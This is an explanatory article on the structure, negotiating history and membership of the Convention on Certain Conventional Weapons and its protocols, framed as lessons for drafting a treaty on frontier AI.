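# The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons: separate protocols under one umbrella treaty, and what they suggest for a treaty on frontier AI

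## What is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, and how is it put together?

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a treaty in which states agree to ban or limit the use of particular weapons in war. A United Nations conference adopted it in Geneva on 10 October 1980, and it entered into force on 2 December 1983. It is part of international humanitarian law, which limits how armed forces may fight and protects people who do not, or no longer, take part in the fighting. It has 128 member states, including the United States, Russia and China.

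The Convention is an umbrella treaty. It is short and contains only general and procedural rules, while the rules on each weapon are in separate agreements called protocols. The five protocols cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby-traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and unexploded munitions left behind by war. A state joins by accepting at least two protocols of its choice. Since 2014 the member states have also discussed autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention, but they have not adopted a protocol on them.

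The drafters of a treaty on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time) will have to decide whether to put every rule into one text or let states accept the rules in parts. States have more than forty years of experience with the second approach through the CCW.

### Two principles, and what "conventional" leaves out

The treaty's full title limits it to weapons "which may be deemed to be excessively injurious or to have indiscriminate effects". Each half of that phrase reflects an older principle of the law of war.

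"Excessively injurious" refers to the ban on unnecessary suffering, which protects soldiers. Weapons may wound and kill under this ban, but they may not worsen injuries without adding to the military result. Protocol I applies this principle to materials such as plastic, because a plastic fragment puts a soldier out of action no better than a steel one does, but a surgeon cannot find it on an X-ray. Sweden applied the same reasoning to lasers in a declaration that appears in the United Nations' *Protocole relatif aux armes à laser aveuglantes*, the official record of Protocol IV. It argued that permanently blinding soldiers with lasers already violated the ban.

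"Indiscriminate effects" refers to the duty of distinction, which protects civilians by requiring attackers to distinguish them from fighters and aim only at fighters and military objects. A weapon is indiscriminate if its user cannot direct it at a military target or cannot limit its effects to that target. Mines are the usual concern because a farmer can set one off as easily as a soldier can, sometimes years after the war. Protocols II, III and V mostly serve this second principle.

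Both principles bind all states, even those that haven't joined the CCW, but they lack detail. A government that wants to keep a weapon can usually argue that the suffering it causes is necessary or that the weapon is accurate enough. A protocol rules out these arguments for one kind of weapon.

The word "conventional" excludes nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, which have their own treaties. The Convention does not define the word, but in UN usage it covers more or less everything that is not a weapon of mass destruction. The word "certain" limits the Convention to a much smaller group. No protocol bans rifles, tanks or ordinary artillery shells, for example, though Protocol V deals with shells that fail to explode.

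### From signature to entry into force

International lawyers use a few terms for the steps by which a state becomes bound by a treaty, and the CCW's history includes examples of each.

A state signs a treaty to announce that it means to join, but signing does not yet oblige it to carry the treaty out. States could sign the CCW for twelve months from 10 April 1981, and fifty did, according to the official list of who has joined and on what terms, which the United Nations publishes as *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons*. A signatory later ratifies the treaty, formally accepting it as binding, usually after its parliament has agreed. Ratification can take decades. Afghanistan signed on the first possible day and ratified on 9 August 2017. Egypt, Sudan and Viet Nam signed the same day and have still not ratified, and neither has Nigeria, which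 signed in January 1982.

A state that missed the signing period can accede, which has the effect of signing and ratifying in one step. Brazil did so in 1995. A state that has either ratified or acceded is a High Contracting Party in the treaty's language, or simply a party.

A treaty has legal effect from the moment it enters into force. The CCW was to enter into force six months after the twentieth state deposited its acceptance, a rule quoted in the United Nations' *Amendement à l'article premier de la Convention*, which records a later change to the text. Poland deposited its ratification on 2 June 1983, and the Convention entered into force on 2 December 1983. For each state that joins later, the Convention also takes effect after six months. It took effect for Afghanistan on 9 February 2018, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention on prohibitions or restrictions on the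 use of certain conventional weapons*.

A reservation is a statement by which a state, on joining, excludes or alters a particular rule for itself. Canada, when it accepted the revised rules on mines, reserved the right to transfer and use a small number of prohibited mines for training and testing, according to the United Nations' *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines*. The United States reserved the right to use certain explosive devices against stocks of food or drink that enemy forces seem likely to consume, according to the United Nations' *Protocole sur l'interdiction ou la limitation de l'emploi des mines*. In most of the statements in these records, a government explains how it interprets a phrase and claims no exemption.

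A protocol is usually an agreement that supplements another treaty. In the CCW, each protocol is legally separate and binds only the states that accept it. An amendment changes an existing text, but it too binds only the parties that accept it, so the old wording does not disappear. Protocol II, for example, has a 1980 version and a 1996 version, each with its own list of parties.

### The eleven articles

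The umbrella text is short enough to read in full. *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* (2004), a booklet edition from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), fits its contents into a single list.

Article 1 defines the kinds of armed conflict in which the rules apply; the parties widened it in 2001 to include civil wars. Article 2 preserves any other duty that a state has under humanitarian law. Article 3 covers signature, and Article 4 covers ratification and accession, including the two-protocol minimum. Article 5 sets the threshold of twenty states and the six-month wait, both for the Convention and for each protocol. Article 6 obliges the parties to make the rules known, above all by teaching them to their armed forces. Article 7 sets out what states owe each other when only some of those in a war have accepted a given protocol.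 Article 8 explains how the parties review the treaty, amend it and add protocols, which in practice they do by consensus. Article 9 lets a party leave on one year's notice, but if it is at war when the year runs out, it stays bound until the conflict is over. Article 10 makes the UN Secretary-General the depositary, who keeps the original text and receives each state's documents. Article 11 gives the Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish versions equal authority.

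The convention's eleven articles cover its scope and how states join, amend and leave it, but none of them restricts any weapon. The restrictions are in the protocols, so Article 4 requires each state that joins to accept at least two of them.

### The instruments and their parties

| Instrument | Subject | Adopted | Entered into force | Parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convention | General and procedural rules | 10 October 1980 | 2 December 1983 | 128 |
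| Protocol I | Fragments that X-rays cannot detect | 10 October 1980 | 2 December 1983 | 121 |
| Protocol II | Mines, booby-traps and other devices | 10 October 1980 | 2 December 1983 | 96 |
| Amended Protocol II | The same, with stricter rules | 3 May 1996 | 3 December 1998 | 107 |
| Protocol III | Incendiary weapons | 10 October 1980 | 2 December 1983 | 117 |
| Protocol IV | Blinding laser weapons | 13 October 1995 | 30 July 1998 | 111 |
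| Amended Article 1 | Extension of the scope to civil wars | 21 December 2001 | 18 May 2004 | 90 |
| Protocol V | Explosive remnants of war | 28 November 2003 | 12 November 2006 | 99 |

The party counts are as of 18 March 2025 and come from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) list, *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW* (2025). For the four instruments adopted since 1995, they match the depositary's records. Other totals circulate, mostly because readers copy them from older editions. One copy of the depositary's list has 126 parties to the Convention, and UNODA's *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW* (2024) has 127. Trinidad and Tobago joined in July 2024, bringing the total to 128. Between the 2024 and 2025 editions, the counts for Protocols I, III, IV and V and for amended Protocol II each rose by one, while the original Protocol II stayed at 96. New parties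 have little reason to accept the original 1980 rules on mines when they can join the stricter amended version.

The 128 parties are 126 of the UN's 193 members, plus the Holy See and the State of Palestine. The negotiators wrote in the preamble that they especially wanted "the militarily significant States" to join (United Nations, 1980). The treaty has done fairly well on that measure, since all five permanent members of the Security Council are parties, as are India, Pakistan and Israel. Iran, North Korea, Syria, Ethiopia, Myanmar and Indonesia have not joined.

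No protocol has all 128 parties, though, so the total overstates how many states each one binds. The amendment that extended the Convention to civil wars has the fewest parties in the table, and 38 of the Convention's parties have yet to accept it.

### Rules on use and rules on possession

A rule on use governs what armed forces do with a weapon in a conflict, while a rule on possession forbids states to develop, make or stockpile it. A ban on transfer lies between the two, because a state may keep the weapons it has but may not sell or give them to anyone else.

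The CCW deals almost entirely with the use of weapons, as its negotiators intended. In the preamble, they wrote of restricting the use of certain weapons and said they hoped that success would help separate disarmament talks end production, stockpiling and proliferation. The ICRC (1981) made the same distinction shortly after the conference, observing that disarmament agreements should, in principle, cover more than limits on use.

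Protocol I only bans the use of weapons whose primary effect is to injure by undetectable fragments. Protocol III limits where and against whom armed forces may use incendiary weapons, but does not ban owning them. The original Protocol II also regulates use, setting out where soldiers may lay mines, what they must record, and how the sides should cooperate in removing the mines afterwards.

Two later texts regulate more than the use of weapons. Protocol IV bars parties from using lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently, or transferring them to anyone, whether a state or an armed group. Amended Protocol II also restricts transfers, including those of any mine whose use it prohibits. Its technical annex comes closer than any other part of the CCW to regulating manufacture, because it requires anti-personnel mines made after 1 January 1997 to contain something that a common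 mine detector can pick up. However, the main text's rule on undetectable mines forbids only their use, and a party may keep old ones.

Protocol V fits neither heading well because its core is a duty to clean up. After the fighting, each party to the conflict must mark and clear the explosive remnants in the territory under its control, according to UNODA's *CCW Protocol V on Explosive Remnants of War*. The protocol also encourages states, but does not require them, to manufacture munitions in ways that leave fewer duds.

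No CCW protocol makes it unlawful to own a weapon. When Hungary accepted amended Protocol II in 1998, it also announced a total ban on developing, producing, acquiring and exporting anti-personnel mines, and promised to destroy its whole stock by the end of 2000. The protocol required none of this. The Mine Ban Convention of 1997, which is separate from the CCW and was already open for signature, did. Its title, as given in the United Nations' *Convention sur l'interdiction de l'emploi, du stockage, de la production*, covers the use, stockpiling, production and transfer of mines, as well as the destruction of existing ones.

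A rule that restricts only the use of a weapon is easier for states to accept than a ban on possession. A state can keep the weapon in case an enemy breaks the rule, and foreign inspectors don't need to count its stocks. But the rule is also easier to abandon under pressure, because the weapon is at hand and the state's forces may have trained with it. States can break a ban on possession secretly in peacetime, so those that agree to one tend to want some way to check on each other.

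A rule on use matters only during a conflict, but a ban on transfer would be of little value if it lapsed in peacetime. The Convention's scope article covers only armed conflict, and several governments evidently saw this as a gap when they accepted Protocol IV. Ireland, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands, among others, declared that any provisions of the protocol that can apply in peacetime must be observed at all times.

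## Why was it built in 1980 as an umbrella with separate protocols?

Mexico proposed the umbrella form in 1978. By then, governments had argued for most of a decade over napalm and other weapons used in the Vietnam War, and had failed once to agree on bans.

The ICRC had already tried to restrict such weapons in the 1950s, when it drafted rules to protect civilians. The rules would have forbidden weapons whose effects can spread beyond the user's control, including incendiary weapons and landmines. The ICRC presented the draft in New Delhi in 1957, but too few governments wanted to turn it into a treaty (Mathews 2001, *The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*).

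The Vietnam War revived debate over banning particular weapons. The best known was napalm, a jellied fuel that sticks to whatever it burns, but critics also objected to anti-personnel mines, fragmentation weapons such as cluster bombs, and new light rifles whose bullets seemed to cause unusually large wounds. An international human rights conference in Teheran condemned napalm bombing in 1968, as Egypt's delegate later recalled in the United Nations' *Summary Record of the Sixth Meeting* (1979). The UN Secretary-General commissioned studies of several weapons, including a 1972 report on napalm.

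At the same time, the ICRC was drafting two treaties to update the Geneva Conventions of 1949, which protect the wounded, prisoners and civilians. These treaties became the Additional Protocols of 1977, which are separate from the CCW's protocols. At a meeting on the drafts in May 1972, government experts proposed that the treaties themselves include limits on napalm, fragmentation weapons, fuel-air explosives and anti-personnel mines.

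### Why the Additional Protocols name no weapons

The Diplomatic Conference that negotiated the Additional Protocols met in Geneva in four sessions between 1974 and 1977 and gave the weapons question to a separate committee. Egypt, Mexico, Norway, Sudan, Sweden, Switzerland and Yugoslavia gave the committee a paper that proposed banning or limiting incendiary weapons, fragmentation weapons, small-calibre bullets, anti-personnel mines and flechettes (small darts that a munition releases in large numbers).

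The ICRC held two expert conferences to help the committee, at Lucerne in autumn 1974 and at Lugano in early 1976. Some experts wanted total bans. Others thought these were out of reach and preferred to limit how armies use the weapons, and the ICRC agreed with this second group. Its vice-president, Jean Pictet, said at the end of the Lugano meeting that minor results with general support were "far better than projects which look dazzling on paper". He feared that rules nobody kept would weaken humanitarian law as a whole.

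The two Cold War superpowers were on the same side of the split. According to Mathews, the United States, the Soviet Union and their larger allies either opposed limits on high-technology anti-personnel weapons or wanted to negotiate them in the UN's disarmament committee instead. On the other side, he lists a number of neutral European and developing states, including Sweden, Switzerland, Egypt and Mexico, which considered these weapons particularly inhumane.

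The voting rules helped the military powers. The Diplomatic Conference could adopt its other texts by a two-thirds majority if necessary, but its weapons committee worked by consensus, so a few states could block any ban. By the last session, governments still disagreed on which weapons to cover and on whether to forbid their use altogether or only against civilians. Additional Protocol I therefore restates the bans on unnecessary suffering and indiscriminate attacks but names no weapon that breaks them. The military powers could accept this, presumably because each government would still judge whether its own weapons were lawful.

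The conference's Resolution 22, of June 1977, recommended that governments meet again to reach agreements on specific conventional weapons. In December the General Assembly called a UN conference for 1979 to reach such agreements and to consider a system of periodic review and further proposals. According to the United Nations' *Report of the Preparatory Conference* (1979), the Assembly also wanted delegates to build on the common ground they had already found, look for more, and seek the broadest possible agreement in each case. The Assembly did not prescribe the form of the agreements.

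### The designs on the table

Delegations prepared for the conference at two sessions in Geneva, in 1978 and 1979. By then the Diplomatic Conference had finished the text of Additional Protocol I, so they could no longer put the weapons rules inside it. Including them would have meant that a state wanting either the weapons rules or the rest of the Protocol had to accept both or enter a reservation. This link was what appealed to supporters, but it also gave the military powers a good reason to refuse.

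A single new treaty containing every ban would also have bound all its members to the same rules. None of the drafts at the preparatory sessions took this form, but some delegations wanted the same result. Yugoslavia was prepared to accept any restriction as long as it was universal. The Palestine Liberation Organization, which attended as a national liberation movement, called for a ban on every category of excessively injurious or indiscriminate weapon. It objected to settling the easy matters and postponing the others indefinitely. But under a single treaty, disagreement over one weapon could have delayed the rules on all the others, and delegates were close to agreement on mines but far from it on napalm.

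Separate treaties would have avoided that delay. Indonesia drafted its proposal on incendiary weapons as a separate treaty, and eleven mostly Western states did the same with mines. The working group on mines noted that its text might become either part of an umbrella treaty or a treaty of its own. But separate treaties would each have needed their own rules on joining and amendment, and would have provided no common forum for weapons on which the talks had failed.

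Mexico's outline combined the two approaches. It proposed a general treaty with optional protocols, and a state's ratification would count only once the state had named at least one protocol it accepted. The outline listed four protocols: incendiary weapons, mines and booby-traps, small-calibre projectiles, and blast and fragmentation weapons. A committee of all the parties would meet at least once a year to review the rules in light of new technology and humanitarian and military needs. Only states bound by a protocol could vote on it.

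Mexico's delegate, Antonio de Icaza, defended this partly by arguing that it was more realistic to ask countries to limit themselves than to hope for general agreements on conventional weapons. He wanted the treaty to give these self-imposed limits international recognition. The idea drew support from both Cold War blocs and from outside them. Viet Nam, Norway and Romania spoke in its favour. So did the delegate of Byelorussia, then a Soviet republic with its own UN seat, who added that the United Kingdom and the Netherlands had taken it up.

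According to the United Nations' *Summary Record of the 4th Meeting* (1979), Austria's delegate expected an umbrella treaty to let the conference adopt a text by consensus and enlarge it later. But he thought it might also defeat the aim of having all the rules apply to everyone, and he left that problem to the lawyers. They never solved it, because a treaty with optional protocols cannot bind every member to all of them.

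States chose the umbrella form because it let military powers join without accepting limits on weapons they meant to keep, and let states that wanted wider bans add more protocols later. According to Mathews, the immediate reason was that delegations saw they would agree on only a few weapons. The form also let them start work on the general articles before they knew how many protocols there would be.

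### Finishing the general treaty

The general articles were still hard to write. A working group under de Icaza began drafting them only when the conference opened in September 1979, and three weeks were not enough to finish. The conference asked the General Assembly for another session of up to four weeks in 1980, according to the United Nations' *Final Report of the Conference to the General Assembly* (1980).

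Some delegations wanted the treaty to enter into force only after all five permanent members of the Security Council had ratified it, because rules on weapons would do little good without the states that had the most weapons. Others refused to give any group of states special status. The United Nations' *Report of the Conference Working Group on a General Treaty* (1980) records that they had still not agreed a week before the conference ended. The final text requires twenty ratifications from any states, and its appeal to the "militarily significant States" appears only in the preamble.

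Delegates also disagreed about where the work should continue. De Icaza asked for an independent review system, warning that disarmament negotiations might be delayed indefinitely if they also had to deal with protecting the victims of war. Byelorussia's delegate wanted to send the difficult weapons to the Committee on Disarmament, which had experience with the subject and would not have to spend time on procedure. A compromise reached in the last days let the treaty's own conferences adopt new protocols, while the preamble acknowledged that the disarmament bodies might also take up the subject. The working group issued its full draft on 9 October 1980, according to the United Nations library catalogue, and the conference adopted the Convention the next day.

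### Why undetectable fragments were easy

Protocol I, the ban on fragments that X-rays cannot detect, is one sentence long. Switzerland and Mexico had proposed such a ban at Lugano, where it found wide support. By the 1978 preparatory session, the proposal had 32 sponsors, including the United States, the United Kingdom and France. The Soviet Union and seven of its allies and constituent republics joined in 1979, bringing the total to forty. The working group agreed to it unanimously, and the conference adopted the sponsors' sentence unchanged.

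The main reason is that states gave up almost nothing by accepting the ban. Hardly any armed force used weapons of this kind, and they had no military advantage over steel ones. The ban covers only weapons whose "primary effect" is to injure by such fragments, which removed a remaining worry for arms makers. A shell with some plastic parts is still lawful if it wounds mainly with steel.

The sentence also gave the delegates little to argue about. It contains no exceptions and applies to both soldiers and civilians, so nobody had to define a military target or a populated area. The mines text, by comparison, still had disputed passages in square brackets when the preparatory conference ended. Delegates could not agree, for example, on whether a mine counted as "remotely delivered" from 1,000 metres or from 2,000, or whether soldiers had to take "effective" precautions or only "feasible" ones.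 The bracketed passages on incendiary weapons still included a total ban.

The proponents of Protocol I had wanted to prohibit a whole range of fragmentation weapons, and Mathews counts the narrow result among their major disappointments. The protocol is weak evidence that the umbrella can produce bans, because it shows only that the military powers would give up a weapon they did not need.

### What the conference dropped

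Small-calibre bullets received the most technical work. Armies were replacing 7.62 mm rifles with lighter ones, often 5.56 mm, which let soldiers carry more ammunition. In a working paper, Mexico, Sweden and Zaire argued that many of the new bullets tumble soon after they enter the body. A tumbling bullet presents a larger surface and gives up its energy quickly, so it destroys tissue much like the expanding "dumdum" bullets that states had prohibited in 1899. The three states conceded that some small bullets remain stable, and concluded that good design could avoid the extra injury.

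Mexico and Sweden turned this into a draft protocol with a laboratory test. Testers would fire the bullet from 50 to 100 metres into a material that behaves like muscle, then measure the energy it released over the first 70 and the first 140 millimetres. The draft had the letters Y and Z in place of the permitted limits. In September 1979 de Icaza himself said the technical data did not yet allow indisputable conclusions. Egypt's delegate thought the data were sufficient and found it hard to see why there was no agreement. The conference adopted a resolution on small-calibre weapons that month but did not adopt a protocol on them.

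Fuel-air explosives do their damage by blast, which they create by spreading a cloud of fuel and detonating it. Mexico, Sweden and Switzerland proposed to allow them only against objects, for instance to clear minefields. Mexico alone proposed the bans on flechettes and on cluster warheads that scatter large numbers of fragments or pellets. The United Nations conference did not examine any of these proposals at length. Its final report attributes this to lack of time and notes that many delegations expected to return to the proposals under the new treaty's review procedure.

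Lack of time is only part of the explanation. Governments had first discussed most of these weapons in 1972, and the drafts of 1978 had between one and three sponsors each, none of them a major military power. Denmark and Japan urged the conference to concentrate on the subjects closest to agreement, which were fragments, mines and incendiary weapons. The conference spent its time on the weapons that the military powers were willing to negotiate about, and even there the advocates of total bans on anti-personnel mines and incendiary weapons had to settle for rules on their use.

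Mexico's yearly committee was dropped too. Under the draft that de Icaza circulated in September 1980, the parties would hold a conference when a majority wanted one, or at any single party's request if ten years passed without one. A separate proposal for a committee of experts to deal with compliance also failed.

### A design for growth or a rescue?

According to one account of the CCW, the umbrella was designed so that states could keep adding protocols as weapons changed. There is good evidence that Mexico intended this. It proposed the form at the first preparatory session, before the conference had given up on restricting any weapon, and its list of protocols covered small-calibre bullets and fragmentation weapons, which the conference later dropped. The General Assembly had asked for periodic review even earlier. Romania's delegate also expected the conference to produce only a first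 step and wanted a general legal framework for later ones.

The other account is that the umbrella rescued a partial agreement from a negotiation that would otherwise have achieved very little. This better explains why the other delegations accepted it. The Diplomatic Conference had just failed to agree on a common set of bans, and the military powers had not changed their minds since. Optional protocols let those powers sign something. The treatment of Mexico's plan also supports this account, because the conference kept the optional protocols but dropped the yearly committee, which would have pressed the parties to keep adding to them.

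The Convention allowed its parties to add protocols but did not require them to. The parties held their first review conference in 1995, twelve years after the Convention entered into force, at the request of France. They have since added a protocol on blinding lasers, which none of the drafts of 1978 and 1979 covered, and one on explosive remnants of war. The latter deals with the unexploded bomblets that cluster bombs leave behind but does not restrict the bombs themselves. Small-calibre bullets, flechettes and fuel-air explosives still have no protocol.

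## How does a state choose its protocols, and who is then bound to whom?

When a state joins the Convention, Article 4 requires it to accept at least two protocols of its choice. It can add others at any time. Each protocol it accepts becomes, for that state, an integral part of the Convention.

In 1980 a state could join in four ways, by accepting all three protocols or any two of them. Five protocols allow 26 combinations: ten pairs, ten sets of three, five sets of four, and the full set. Counting amended Protocol II as a sixth option would raise the number to 57.

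The newer protocols count towards the minimum number a state must accept to join. Cameroon joined in 2006 with amended Protocol II and Protocol IV, and the Dominican Republic joined in 2010 with those two and Protocol V. Neither has accepted any of the three original protocols, according to UNODA's grid.

### The threshold of twenty

Under Article 5, each protocol enters into force separately, six months after the twentieth state accepts it. The three original protocols all reached twenty on 2 June 1983, because each of the first twenty states to ratify the Convention accepted all three. Protocol IV reached twenty with Hungary's acceptance on 30 January 1998, according to the dates in the United Nations' *Protocole additionnel à la Convention sur l'interdiction ou la limitation de l'emploi*. Lithuania became the twentieth state to accept amended Protocol II on 3 June 1998, according to the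 United Nations' *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines, Booby-Traps*. Protocol V passed twenty on 12 May 2006, when Albania, Liechtenstein and Switzerland all accepted it, according to the United Nations' *Protocole relatif aux restes explosifs de guerre*. Each protocol received its twentieth acceptance between two and three years after it was adopted.

A protocol can enter into force without the major military powers because only twenty states need to accept it. The Soviet Union and China were among the first twenty states to ratify the Convention, but none of the five permanent members of the Security Council was among the first twenty to accept Protocol IV, Protocol V or amended Protocol II. The rejected proposal to wait for all five permanent members would have delayed the Convention's entry into force until September 1995, and the same condition would have delayed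 Protocol V until November 2024.

### What two states owe each other

Article 7 deals with wars in which the states involved have accepted different protocols. If one of these states has not accepted a protocol, those that have "shall remain bound by" the Convention and that protocol "in their mutual relations", according to the United Nations treaty text.

Under Article 7, the parties to a protocol remain bound to each other in a war even if a state that has not accepted the protocol joins it. Older treaties often worked differently. The 1899 declaration against expanding bullets, for example, stopped binding its parties in a war as soon as a state outside it joined either side.

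A state that has not accepted a protocol, or has not joined the Convention at all, can also bring itself under the rules. It must accept them, notify the depositary and follow them in practice. The states already bound then owe it the same treatment.

The article's fourth paragraph extends this to movements fighting colonial rule, foreign occupation or a racist regime. If such a movement undertakes to apply the Convention, the rules bind both it and the state it is fighting. According to the United Nations record of declarations, Israel, Türkiye and Singapore excluded the whole paragraph. The United States excluded the part that covers states that are not party to Additional Protocol I, which is the only part that could apply to it. The United Kingdom agreed to honour such an undertaking only if it had itself recognised the movement as genuinely representing a people.

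### A worked example

Suppose State A has accepted Protocols I and II, State B has accepted I, III and IV, and State C has accepted all five. None has made a reservation, and the six-month waits are over.

| Pair | Protocols in force between them | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | I | Undetectable fragments |
| A and C | I and II | Fragments; mines and booby-traps |
| B and C | I, III and IV | Fragments; incendiary weapons; blinding lasers |

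In a war between A and B, only the protocol banning undetectable fragments applies. B has accepted the ban on using blinding lasers, but that ban does not bind it toward A. B still may not sell such lasers to A, because it has an obligation to C and every other party to Protocol IV not to transfer them to anyone. The general principles against unnecessary suffering and indiscriminate attacks still bind both sides, so A may not burn B's villages even though A has not accepted Protocol III.

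Suppose A and B go to war together against C. Protocol I applies between C and each of its enemies. C must also follow the rules on mines towards A, and the rules on incendiary weapons and lasers towards B. Protocol V creates no duties among the three, because only C has accepted it.

This is manageable if A and B fight in different places. If their troops share a front, C cannot lay a minefield that only B's soldiers will walk into, so it has to follow Protocol II towards both or break it towards A. The allies have a similar problem, because limits on incendiary weapons apply to B's aircraft but not to A's. If A wanted the protection of Protocol III during the war, it could accept and apply the protocol and notify the depositary under Article 7. B and C would then have to follow the protocol towards A.

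The mines protocol has two versions, from 1980 and 1996. Mexico has accepted only the first and Estonia only the second, so they have no version in common. Under general treaty law, the 1980 version may apply between them unless Estonia intended otherwise.

### Leaving

Article 9 lets a party withdraw from a single protocol or from the whole Convention, and leaving the Convention means leaving every protocol. Both require a year's notice. The extension for a party at war also covers occupations, and it lasts until prisoners and other protected people have been released or returned home. A government therefore cannot escape the rules by giving notice in the middle of a war. It would have to plan more than a year ahead and stay out of war until the notice expired.

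A withdrawal releases only the state that leaves, and it does not excuse anything that state did before the withdrawal took effect. A state must accept at least two protocols to join, but Article 9 does not mention this minimum, so the treaty does not settle what happens if a party with two protocols gives up one. The question has not come up, since the United Nations list records no withdrawals.

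### What nine states have accepted

The table gives the date on which each state notified the depositary. It leaves out the amended scope article, which states accept separately.

| State | I | II (1980) | Amended II | III | IV | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 24 Mar 1995 | 24 Mar 1995 | 24 May 1999 | 21 Jan 2009 | 21 Jan 2009 | 21 Jan 2009 |
| Russia | 10 Jun 1982 | 10 Jun 1982 | 2 Mar 2005 | 10 Jun 1982 | 9 Sep 1999 | 21 Jul 2008 |
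| China | 7 Apr 1982 | 7 Apr 1982 | 4 Nov 1998 | 7 Apr 1982 | 4 Nov 1998 | 10 Jun 2010 |
| India | 1 Mar 1984 | 1 Mar 1984 | 2 Sep 1999 | 1 Mar 1984 | 2 Sep 1999 | 18 May 2005 |
| Israel | 22 Mar 1995 | 22 Mar 1995 | 30 Oct 2000 | no | 30 Oct 2000 | no |
| United Kingdom | 13 Feb 1995 | 13 Feb 1995 | 11 Feb 1999 | 13 Feb 1995 | 11 Feb 1999 | 13 May 2024 |
| France | 4 Mar 1988 | 4 Mar 1988 | 23 Jul 1998 | 18 Jul 2002 | 30 Jun 1998 | 31 Oct 2006 |
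| Türkiye | 2 Mar 2005 | no | 2 Mar 2005 | no | 2 Mar 2005 | no |
| Ukraine | 23 Jun 1982 | 23 Jun 1982 | 15 Dec 1999 | 23 Jun 1982 | 28 May 2003 | 17 May 2005 |

The dates for Protocols I, II and III come from the United Nations page on the Convention, and those for amended Protocol II, Protocol IV and Protocol V come from the UN page on each protocol. Russia's 1982 entries record the Soviet Union's ratification. Ukraine was then a Soviet republic but had its own UN seat and ratified for itself.

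All nine states have accepted Protocol I, Protocol IV and amended Protocol II. The gaps are in the rules on incendiary weapons and explosive remnants of war, which neither Israel nor Türkiye has accepted. The nine states form 36 pairs, and in the 15 that include Israel or Türkiye, neither set of rules applies between the two states. Russia and Ukraine, by contrast, had both accepted every protocol by July 2008, so the same protocols bound both when Russia invaded in 2022.

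Adding a single protocol can take a long time, even for a state that has accepted everything else. The UK presented the text of Protocol V to Parliament in November 2023, twenty years after the protocol was adopted, according to the UK Government's *Protocol on Explosive Remnants of War* (2023).

### How the United States joined

The United States signed the Convention on 8 April 1982, two days before the signing period ended. In a statement at the time, it reserved the right to choose among the protocols when it ratified. It ratified on 24 March 1995 and accepted only Protocols I and II, the minimum number allowed.

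The Convention took effect for the United States on 24 September 1995, the day before the first review conference opened in Vienna. Italy, Belgium, the United Kingdom, Ireland and Israel had joined in the nine weeks before the American ratification. The approaching conference was probably part of the reason, as any state that joined by late March would be a full party in time for it. Of these six states, only Israel and the United States joined without accepting Protocol III.

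The United States added amended Protocol II in 1999. On 21 January 2009, nearly 27 years after signing the Convention, it accepted Protocols III, IV and V and the amended scope article, with a reservation that allows it some uses of incendiary weapons near civilians.

### Did the choice bring in more states?

Supporters of optional protocols argue that a state can reject one rule and still accept the others, and that it may accept the rejected rule once it is used to the treaty. A single package would keep that state out altogether.

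The early record gives this argument little support. Twenty-eight states joined before France became the first to leave a protocol out, in 1988. Of the 56 current parties that had joined by the end of 1995, 51 accepted all three original protocols when they joined. The five exceptions were France, Benin, the United States, Israel and Jordan.

Those five matter more than their number suggests, because they include France and the United States, both permanent members of the Security Council. Each waited fourteen years after joining to accept Protocol III. If acceptance had been compulsory, both might have stayed outside the treaty that long, and the United States would not have been a party during the talks that produced the laser ban and the stricter rules on mines. A single package would not necessarily have excluded them, since they might have joined with a reservation to Protocol III. Still,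 the option to choose protocols seems to have helped attract the kind of state that the drafters found hardest to win over.

The promise of accession in steps has held up about as well. Of the five early exceptions, France, the United States and Benin later accepted rules on all five subjects, though Benin took thirty years. Israel and Jordan added amended Protocol II in 2000, and Israel added Protocol IV on the same day, but neither has accepted anything since. About 85 of the 128 parties have accepted rules on all five subjects, counting either version of the mines protocol. Parties are not required to accept further protocols, and those that do can take decades.

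### Did it make entry too cheap?

Critics worry that a state can join without giving anything up. The least demanding combination would be Protocols I and IV, since Protocol I required states to give up almost nothing and no state had used lasers designed to blind when the parties adopted Protocol IV. A government could accept both without changing its arsenal, call itself a party, and take part in decisions on new protocols.

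No party has accepted only those two. Four parties have accepted only the minimum of two protocols, and all four have included one on mines. Burundi and Côte d'Ivoire have Protocols II and V, Malawi has I and II, and Monaco has I and amended II.

The totals also suggest that ease of compliance is not the main attraction. Nearly as many states have accepted at least one version of the mines protocol as have accepted Protocol I, although the rules on mines require far more of an army. The laser ban has fewer parties than the limits on incendiary weapons, even though it places almost no burden on governments.

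The protocols' ages explain the order better than their costs do. A new protocol starts with no parties, and every government already in the Convention has to go through its own approval process again to join it. Many do so slowly even when they have no apparent objection. A drawback of the umbrella design is that a state that joins early is not automatically bound by protocols the other parties agree on later.

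The critics have a stronger case against states that leave out one awkward subject. A small group of parties have accepted neither version of the mines protocol. Some, such as Algeria and Qatar, belong to the stricter Mine Ban Convention, but Singapore and Saudi Arabia do not. Singapore joined the CCW only in September 2023, when it accepted Protocols I, III and IV. Eleven parties, including Israel, Türkiye and South Korea, have not accepted Protocol III.

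A state that has not accepted a protocol does not necessarily want to keep the weapon. Mexico, which proposed the umbrella treaty, has not accepted amended Protocol II or Protocol V. But it belongs to the Mine Ban Convention, so keeping the right to lay anti-personnel mines can hardly be its reason.

### Do enemies end up with unequal duties?

Article 7 largely prevents a state from holding another state to a protocol that it has not accepted itself. Two states are bound to each other only by the protocols that both have accepted. Greece has accepted Protocol III and Türkiye has not, so in a war between them Greece would not owe Türkiye compliance with its rules.

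A government that declines a protocol therefore gives up protection for its own soldiers and civilians. This should give it a reason to accept, but a weak one if it expects to use the weapon more than its enemies will. For example, two armies can be equally free under the law to drop incendiary bombs even though only one has an air force.

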